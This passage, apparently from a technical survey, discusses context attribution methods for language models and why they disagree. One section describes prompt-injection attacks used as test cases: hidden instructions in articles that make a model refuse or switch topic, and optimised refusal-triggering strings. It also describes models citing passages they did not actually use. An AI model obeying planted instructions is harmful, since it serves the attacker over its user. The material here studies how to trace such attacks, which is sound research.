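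The three perturbation methods had similar coverage once Walker and Ewetz included indirect influence. The range of coverage scores narrowed from 0.191–0.368 to 0.442–0.458 on Qwen3-4B, and also narrowed on the other three models. Part of the methods' original disagreement may therefore have come from ignoring intermediate text. We can't be sure, because two methods can have the same coverage and still mark different sentences.

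Methods can also disagree about whole passages. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring HotpotQA passages, the models answered better with AT2's selection than with those of average attention or a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations. AT2 must therefore have chosen different passages from each of the other methods for at least some questions. Finding out how often would require counting the overlap directly, because answer quality doesn't measure it.

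### Different outputs, units and baselines

Plain perturbation and context length probing replace the same sentences with the same tokens. Plain perturbation then measures the change in the log-probability of what the model wrote, while context length probing uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure the change in the whole distribution over next tokens.

Suppose the museum context includes the misleading plaque that gives the year as 1978. With the plaque, the model assigns 60% to 1987, 30% to 1978 and 10% to everything else. Without it, these become 90%, 2% and 8%. Removing the plaque raises the log-probability of 1987 by 0.41, so plain perturbation gives the plaque a negative score, −0.41. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.59, so context length probing gives it a positive score. Both scores are correct, because the plaque made the response less likely and also had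 a large effect on the model's predictions.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of output can matter. The researchers looked for attention heads that help a model translate an ambiguous word, such as a pronoun, by using a clue elsewhere in the text. They raised a head's attention to the clue to 99% and checked whether the model chose the right translation more often. They then tested whether gradients could predict which heads would help.

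On EuroLLM 1.7B, the gradient of the correct word's log-probability had an average precision of only 0.005. With the same heads, examples and gradient technique, a gradient based on the difference in probability between the correct word and its wrong alternatives reached 0.54. Using the difference probably worked better because it was closer to the accuracy test, which also compares correct and wrong translations. The gap was much smaller in one of the other settings, at 0.36 against 0.48.

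The study by Maka and colleagues concerns heads rather than sources and compares attention and gradients by how each relates to accuracy, so it offers only indirect evidence about why the two kinds of score can differ. The researchers found many heads with high average attention to a clue for which increasing that attention didn't improve accuracy. For two of these heads, they also reduced the attention, and accuracy didn't fall significantly. They suggest that other heads perform the same function, which would make these heads redundant in much the same way as sentences A and B.

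They also found that as they varied the attention, gradients for individual examples could change sign, while the average over many examples changed steadily. Context attribution usually explains one response, without this averaging, so a gradient method may disagree with a removal method on a particular response even if the two agree well on average.

Methods can also disagree because they score different units, such as tokens or sentences. Suppose one sentence contains a three-token name, and deleting any one of those tokens lowers the response's log-probability by 3.0, as does deleting the whole sentence. Another sentence has one important token, and deleting it lowers the log-probability by 4.0. Adding up token scores ranks the first sentence higher, 9.0 to 4.0, because the sum counts the loss of the name three times. Deleting whole sentences ranks the second higher, 4.0 to 3.0.

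A method's baseline is what it compares the source with. Plain perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens, whereas ReAGent replaces it with text that another language model predicts. If that text supplies the same fact, the sentence will look unimportant. In Walker and Ewetz's experiment, Integrated Gradients used the embedding of an end-of-text token as its baseline, much like plain perturbation. But it gradually changed the whole input from the baseline to the actual embeddings, all together, so the two methods still estimated different quantities.

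### Checking that two methods are comparable

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol to follow before reporting that two methods disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same numerical output and divide the input into the same units.
2. Compare how they define the absence of a feature, and which baselines they use.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
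4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the first three steps match.

Their survey treats attribution for large language models as an open problem, so applying the protocol to contexts requires some care. Both methods should explain the same statement in the same response, because a model can write something different each time. A comparison of several methods over many responses should check this for every method, since methods that explain different text can appear to differ in quality.

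The HotpotQA example about magazines would call for the third step, refitting the surrogate with many more ablations. If the scattered fragments disappeared, the original disagreement would have been sampling error. Comparing average attention with the surrogate fails at the first step, because attention weights don't estimate the change in any particular output. We can still compare their rankings or run both through the same test, but a difference in ranking alone doesn't show that either method is wrong.

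In the museum example, leave-one-out and the linear fit pass the first three steps and differ only in which versions of the context they use. Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle, that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods also share a perturbation distribution. On that principle, the difference between leave-one-out and the linear fit reflects the choice of method, not the model.

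### What disagreement can reveal

The principle seems too strong for these two methods. They give identical scores whenever the sources' effects are additive, so a difference between their exact scores means that the model's behaviour on this context depends on interactions between the sources.

We can even tell something about the kind of interaction. The table shows two sources whose joint removal always lowers the log-probability by 5.0.

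| How the two sources work | Leave-one-out score of each | Linear-fit weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributes 2.5 independently | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Either one is enough | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Both are necessary | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The linear fit can't distinguish the three cases. Leave-one-out can't distinguish a duplicate from an irrelevant source, because both score zero. Together, the two methods identify the duplicate, as with sentence A in the museum example.

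This check requires a fit with little sampling error. It fails when a context contains ten copies of a fact, because both methods then score every copy close to zero, and their agreement is misleading.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between two methods mainly rules out errors they are unlikely to share. Suppose again that 0.9 of the drop from removing C is an artefact of deletion. Leave-one-out and the linear fit still give C scores of 1.0 and 1.05, since both use the same measurements. Nearly all of each score comes from the artefact, so their close agreement doesn't show that either is reliable.

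Methods with different procedures can share errors too. Average attention and the gradient norm both tend to favour long sentences, so their rankings could correlate even if neither revealed much about which sentences mattered. Comparing both with a ranking by length alone would show how much of their agreement comes from this bias. Agreement that remains after such checks is more persuasive, but confirming that the methods are right would require outside evidence, such as labels recording where the answer came from.

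Researchers can also increase agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes controlling the amount of disagreement during model training. If training makes the model's behaviour more nearly additive, the methods may agree because there is less interaction for them to summarise differently. But they could also agree because they make the same mistakes, and a higher correlation between their scores wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

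## Tests whose answer does not come from an attribution method

When attribution methods disagree, or agree for a bad reason, it helps to test them on cases where the right answer is known before any method is run. Researchers have built such cases by planting text in the context, asking questions that only one line can answer, having people mark the evidence, and controlling what the model could have remembered. Looser tests check whether the scores are useful for some task. None of these tests measures how far a fixed response's log-probability falls when sources are removed, so none repeats the calculation behind leave-one-out or ContextCite. But they depend on assumptions about why the model responded as it did, and some favor particular methods for other reasons.

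### Planted instructions

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as a line in a web page that tells the model to refuse the user's request. If the model obeys, the injection presumably caused the response, and a good attribution method should rank it first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite this way and report that it ranked the injection first more than 95% of the time, though their detailed results vary by attack.

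| Attack | Model | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Optimised string that triggers a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Optimised text wrapped around a message | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% | 100% |

Pooling the 133 cases gives about 95%, and more than two thirds of those cases come from the attack that was easiest to trace. Even 85% is far better than chance, since randomly ranking the sentences of a 100-sentence article would put the injection first 1% of the time.

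In one handwritten case, the context is an article about a Transformers comic book and the query is "What are transformers?" The planted line is an instruction to write about the neural network architecture instead. For the refusal attack, the researchers searched for a short string of characters that would stop the model from summarising an article. They made 1,000 attempts and kept the 22 that worked.

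The experimenters know the answer because they inserted the text themselves. A high score shows that a method can find one source that dominates the response. The test still assumes that the planted text did dominate, and in one of ContextCite's misses it may not have. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the model refuses to discuss this article even without the planted text. The test therefore counted what was probably the correct attribution as a mistake.

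Some of the other misses are also debatable. In one, an article about a pool player contained an injected instruction to mention 10-ball, a variety of pool. The model did so in an otherwise ordinary answer, and ContextCite ranked the injection in the top three but not first. Most of the answer came from the article, so it isn't obvious that the injection should have ranked first.

The experiment includes no results for attention, gradients or leave-one-out, so it can't show that ContextCite finds injections better than they do. Leave-one-out would probably do well, because removing an instruction that dictates the whole response should make that response very unlikely. The 2025 paper that introduced TracLLM, which repeatedly splits the context in half, also plants malicious text in long contexts and checks whether TracLLM finds it. The paper's labels depend on the same assumption.

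### Random key-value lookup

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which the context is a list of about 5,000 tokens that pairs randomly generated keys with random values, and the model has to give the value of one key. The model can't have learned that value in training, and only one entry contains it, so if the model answers correctly, it must have read that entry. The table shows how often each method picked the right entry in 500 examples.

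| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 100% | 100% |
| ContextCite, 64 ablations | 100% | 100% |
| ContextCite, 8 ablations | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 91.0% | 73.4% |

The result for ContextCite with eight ablations is easy to interpret because the lookup test leaves few possible causes of error. Eight ablations allow only 256 patterns of presence and absence for each entry. In a long list, another entry will sometimes share the right entry's pattern, and then the two can't be distinguished from the measurements. With 64 ablations this practically never happens. The lookup test is therefore a good way to check whether a method has a large enough budget.

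A perfect score means less. Xiao and colleagues point out that a program searching for an exact match would also get 100%, and such a program never runs the language model. They treat the task as something any attribution method ought to pass. A method that fails it has a problem, but one that passes may still be poor at explaining responses that paraphrase or combine sources. (A general-purpose text-embedding model, which compares meanings, managed only 57.8%.)

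The task also suits TokenShapley, which gives a context token a positive score only if it is identical to the response token being explained. In a lookup task, the answer always appears word for word in the context. In the earlier example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", nothing in the context matches "34", so TokenShapley would find no source for the age. The lookup test therefore favours methods that look for copied text, even though its labels do not come from any attribution method.

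### Evidence that people have marked

Three of the datasets in the TokenShapley paper include evidence marked by people. In two of them, QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular, annotators linked key words of an answer to the passage that contains them. TokenShapley picked the marked passage in 91% to 93% of the 1,319 QuoteSum examples, depending on the model, and in 82% to 85% of the 197 Verifiability-Granular examples. Comparing hidden states picked it in 76% to 84% and 62% to 71%, respectively. The paper reports no ContextCite results on either dataset.

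One study tested ContextCite and other methods on Natural Questions. Each method chose five sentences from a Wikipedia page, and the reference was the text that annotators had labelled as the answer. The same study included a removal test on news summaries, which allows a rough comparison between metrics based on human labels and metrics based on removal.

| Method | F1 against marked evidence, Natural Questions | Log-probability drop, CNN DailyMail with Llama-3.1-8B |
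|---|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 0.417 | 1.01 |
| ContextCite, 64 ablations | 0.405 | 1.38 |
| ContextCite, 8 ablations | 0.329 | 0.88 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.178 | 0.72 |
| Text-embedding similarity | 0.094 | 0.46 |

ContextCite with 64 ablations has a clear lead on the removal test but trails TokenShapley by 0.012 in F1 on the marked evidence. Xiao and colleagues attribute its lead to directly optimising the log-probability drop. That fits the argument about shared procedures, although the F1 gap is tiny and the two columns use different datasets. The other three methods are in the same order in both columns, so the choice of test seems to matter little for methods that perform badly enough.

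A high score here shows plausibility and corroboration, as it did when annotators judged the citations from MIRAGE. It shows contribution only if we assume that the model relied on the same text a person would. QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular also supply the answers. The models in the experiment didn't write them, so no passage led those models to write them. At most, we could ask which passage makes a given model more likely to write a given answer.

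### AttriWiki: leaving the model one place to look

Two papers from 2026 label answers by whether they came from the context or from the model's weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, do this by making only one of the two available. Their dataset, AttriWiki, starts from Wikipedia passages and goes through five steps for each language model:

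1. Choose up to three names in a passage, such as people or places.
2. Ask the model for each name without showing it the passage, using three different prompts. If any prompt produces the name, count it as known.
3. If the name is known, have GPT-4o-mini remove every mention of it from the passage, so that the model has to supply it from its weights.
4. If the name is unknown, leave it in the passage and remove a different name, so that both kinds of passage have had something taken out.
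5. Add an unfinished sentence that describes the person or thing and ends with "is called", and let the model complete it.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The procedure deletes text but does not measure how a deletion changes the probability of a response. The label depends on what the model could recall in step 2 and on which names the passage still contains. It is wrong if the three prompts failed to bring out something the model knew, or if the rewritten passage still contains a trace of the name. Brink and colleagues designed the tests to err toward counting a name as known, because a name wrongly marked "unknown" would leave both sources available.

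They used the labels to train probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.95 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carries some information about the label, but much less than the hidden states do.

It is harder to tell what the probes detect. The name is unfamiliar to the model and present in the prompt in the "context" examples, but familiar and absent in the "weights" examples. A probe could do well just by detecting whether the name the model is writing appeared earlier in the text. The probes also worked on a benchmark where the context contradicts information stored in the model's weights, but this doesn't rule out the shortcut, because there too an answer taken from the context appears in the prompt and an answer from the weights doesn't.

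The labels also can't directly score a context attribution method, because they don't identify a source. Even "weights" doesn't mean that the context was irrelevant. Suppose a passage describes a museum without naming it, and the model recognises the museum and supplies the name. The name came from the weights, but without the description the model would have had no idea which museum was meant. A contributive method should give the description a high score, and anyone who expected scores near zero for all "weights" examples would count this as an error. (Trinh and colleagues' provenance labels do apply to individual passages, but they record where a passage came from and not whether the model used it.)

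The unknown names could also be used for a version of the key-value test in ordinary prose. When the passage mentions such a name only once, the model could have found it only there. An exact text search would still solve this test.

### Cited but Unused: changing a value in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, leave both the context and the model's memory available, and change what the context says:

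1. Have the model answer a question using five retrieved passages.
2. Find a number or year that appears in both the answer and the passages, and skip the question if it contains the value too.
3. Replace the value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. Ask again. If the new answer contains the false value, label the claim contextual. If it repeats the original value, label it as coming from memory.

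For example, when the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, so that claim was contextual. When they dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 but cited the passages anyway.

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. This is well below the maximum of 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for citations, partly because that maximum comes from a set-up designed to provoke the behaviour.

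The model wrote a new answer to a complete but altered text, so the labelling did not involve removal. Abbas and colleagues then tested how well ten signals, including one of their own, could separate the two kinds of claim. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a random claim from memory gets a higher suspicion score than a random contextual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

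| What the signal measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Predictions with and without the context, at the disputed token | 0.79 |
| Predictions with and without the context, over the sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Passage-level attribution, including leave-one-out | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite itself was run on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 ablations per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, no better than guessing, and leave-one-out reached 0.541 on the same claims.

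The averages include a model with only six claims from memory. Without that model, the top figure falls to about 0.77 and leave-one-out's to about 0.60, so the gap remains. The comparison includes no attention or gradient methods, and every attribution method except ContextCite is a reimplementation of the quantity it computes.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that deletion separates the two kinds of claim only weakly. But the best signal in the table also comes from deletion, since it compares the model's predictions with and without the entire context. It differs from leave-one-out in how much it removes and where it measures the effect. Retrieved passages often repeat a fact, so removing one may change little, while removing all of them removes every copy. A sentence also has roughly a dozen tokens, most of which provide no evidence of where the disputed value came from. The result is evidence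 against removing one passage at a time for this purpose, not against deletion in general.

Nobody designed the passage-level methods for this purpose either, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. They turned leave-one-out into a detector by using the largest drop for any passage, or the sum of the drops, to measure how much the claim depended on the context. A method could rank the five passages perfectly and still do badly on this test, so the AUROC figures are weak evidence of whether ContextCite's top-ranked passage is the right one.

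### What the best signal detects

Abbas and colleagues show that a seemingly good AUROC of 0.79 for detecting whether the model used the context mostly reflects the model's prior knowledge. They checked whether Qwen2.5-7B could produce each value without any passages.

| Could the model produce the value without the context? | Claims | From memory | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 0.651 |
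| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 0.812 |

Claims from memory are more common among values the model already knew, so detecting whether the model knew a value is enough to beat guessing. The signal is much weaker within the known values, where it matters most to distinguish what the model knew from what it used. The model followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 claims with known values, even though it could have answered without them.

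The signal also requires knowing which token is in dispute, which the labelling procedure provides but a user wouldn't know. When the researchers instead scored every number in the answer and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC on this model fell from 0.760 to 0.668. They conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on.

### How far to trust the substitution labels

An early version of the procedure replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its body, and a model that took the year from the title was counted as answering from memory. Correcting this lowered the measured rate of answering from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

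The labels also depend on how far the false value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate is 4.6% when a date is moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it is moved by 120 to 200 years. The same claim can evidently count as contextual under a small change and as memory under a large one, because the model rejects implausible dates. Abbas and colleagues say their measure is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence than as provenance in general.

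Three annotators who didn't see the labels judged 120 answers from the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and their majority judgment matched the label in 83% of the labelled cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the label was "contextual" and the annotators chose "memory". Most of these answers repeated the false value but included an objection that it looked wrong, so the right label is unclear.

The near-chance result for support checking is also less informative than it looks. Abbas and colleagues attribute it to models answering from memory and then citing a passage that agrees with the answer. That can't be the explanation, because the substitution had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for 96.5% of the cited contextual claims and for none of the 35 claims from memory. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated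 the two groups almost perfectly, so the automatic checker must have overlooked wrong numbers. Because whether a claim has support nearly coincides with where it came from on the edited passages, a better checker could score very well without measuring where any answer came from.

### Whether the scores are useful

In the AT2 experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested attribution scores by using them to shorten HotpotQA contexts. Each question comes with several passages, only two of which are needed to answer it. The model answers once with all the passages, AT2 scores each passage, and the model answers again with only the k highest-scoring ones. They measured how well the second answer matched the dataset's answer, averaged over 4,000 questions.

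AT2's selections led to better answers than the full context, or than the selections made by average attention or a surrogate model. This version of AT2 had learned its coefficients from HotpotQA training examples. The ContextCite paper had earlier found that pruning the context helped on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, in tests on 1,000 examples from each.

The correct answers come from the dataset, but the test still involves removal, because the experimenter deletes every passage that a method ranked low. Unlike a removal test, it lets the model write a new response and scores that response on whether it is correct, rather than on whether it repeats the first one. Trinh and colleagues' accuracy metric has a similar component, which keeps only the top passages.

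A high score shows that the selected passages are useful for answering the question. It shows that the model relied on them in its first response only if we assume that the useful passages are the ones the model used. They often are, but not when the first response was wrong. In the earlier museum example, the model misread a sentence about the town library and gave the wrong date for the museum's plans. A faithful method ranks the library sentence first, so pruning to the top source keeps the sentence that misled the model. Pruning by relevance to the question would discard that sentence and might fix the answer. Pruning can therefore penalise a faithful method when the response is wrong, which is when someone tracing the error most needs that method.

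The experiment's upper reference point has the same bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare AT2 with an ideal selection, the two passages that the dataset marks as necessary, regardless of which passages the model used. They don't compare it with a search tool that ranks passages by relevance without looking inside the model. If such a tool did as well as AT2, the experiment would be evidence that AT2 finds relevant text, which is useful but not the same as finding the text that caused the model's answer.

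The ContextCite paper includes another test of usefulness, in which Llama-3-8B judges whether its own answers are correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is suspect if the sources that led to it don't support it. The model was substantially better at this task when it saw only ContextCite's top sources than when it saw the whole context. But that may be because shorter contexts are easier to check against, so the natural comparison would again be with sources selected by relevance.

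### How neutral these tests are

None of the labels in this section come from an attribution method's scores, but most still come from comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

| Test | Why the label counts as right |
|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Without it, the model would have responded differently |
| Key-value lookup | With another value in that entry, the model would have given that value |
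| AttriWiki | The model could, or could not, name the thing without the passage |
| Cited but Unused | The answer changed, or stayed the same, when the passages stated a false value |
| Human-marked evidence | People judged that the passage supports the answer |
| Pruning | The model answered correctly from the selected passages |

The clearest case is the planted instruction, which we call the cause because the model wouldn't have written that response without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this for the Tupper Lake article by removing the instruction and running the model again. That is very close to a leave-one-out measurement, except that the model writes a new response. A planted test can't justify defining influence by removal, because its labels already depend on that definition.

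The table also includes two comparisons, removing text and changing it, that can give conflicting results for the same response. Suppose the model has learned that the museum opened in 1987, and every sentence in the context about its opening also gives that year. If we delete those sentences, the model still writes 1987, so the context seems to make no difference. If we change the year to 1990 throughout and the model writes 1990, the context seems to decide the answer. Both observations are correct, because the first tests whether the model can produce the answer without the context and the second tests whether changing the context changes the answer. Of the 425 claims in that analysis, 191 (45%) probably have this structure, since Qwen2.5-7B could have made them without the passages but changed them when the passages changed. People who define use by removal may disagree with people who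 define it by substitution about where these answers came from.

Planted and lookup tests avoid most of this trouble because they are simple. When one source has a large effect and nothing else can replace it, leave-one-out, a linear fit to random ablations and Shapley values all rank it first. Deleting it, masking it and replacing it with something harmless should also give similar results. A method that misses such a source probably has a fault, such as sampling error or poorly chosen attention heads. But we can't use these tests to decide whether leave-one-out or the linear fit summarises the model better, because the two differ only when sources interact.

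A harder version could plant the same instruction in two places. Each copy would score near zero under leave-one-out and about half of the joint effect under the linear fit, like sentences A and B in the museum example. The experimenter knows that the two copies together caused the response, but the methods disagree about whether each copy should get a high score. The designer has to decide this in advance, and the answer may depend on the intended use. Someone looking for attacks needs to find both copies, because the attack still works if one remains, so for that purpose a method should rank both near the top.

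Networks with hand-set weights, such as AttributionLab's image classifiers, come closer to providing neutral labels because their designers can tell from the weights which inputs matter. Nobody can yet build a capable language model this way.

Ordinary responses are also less tidy than the constructed cases. In one randomly chosen example from the ContextCite paper, Llama-3-8B summarises a news story about the arrest of a gambling firm's director. ContextCite's four highest scores for one sentence of the summary are 34.3, 19.1, 18.4 and 10.8, all for parts of the article that describe much the same events. We have no label for how to divide the credit among them. Good results on planted instructions give us some reason to trust the method's top-scoring source when one source dominates, but much less reason to trust the order or size of scores like these.
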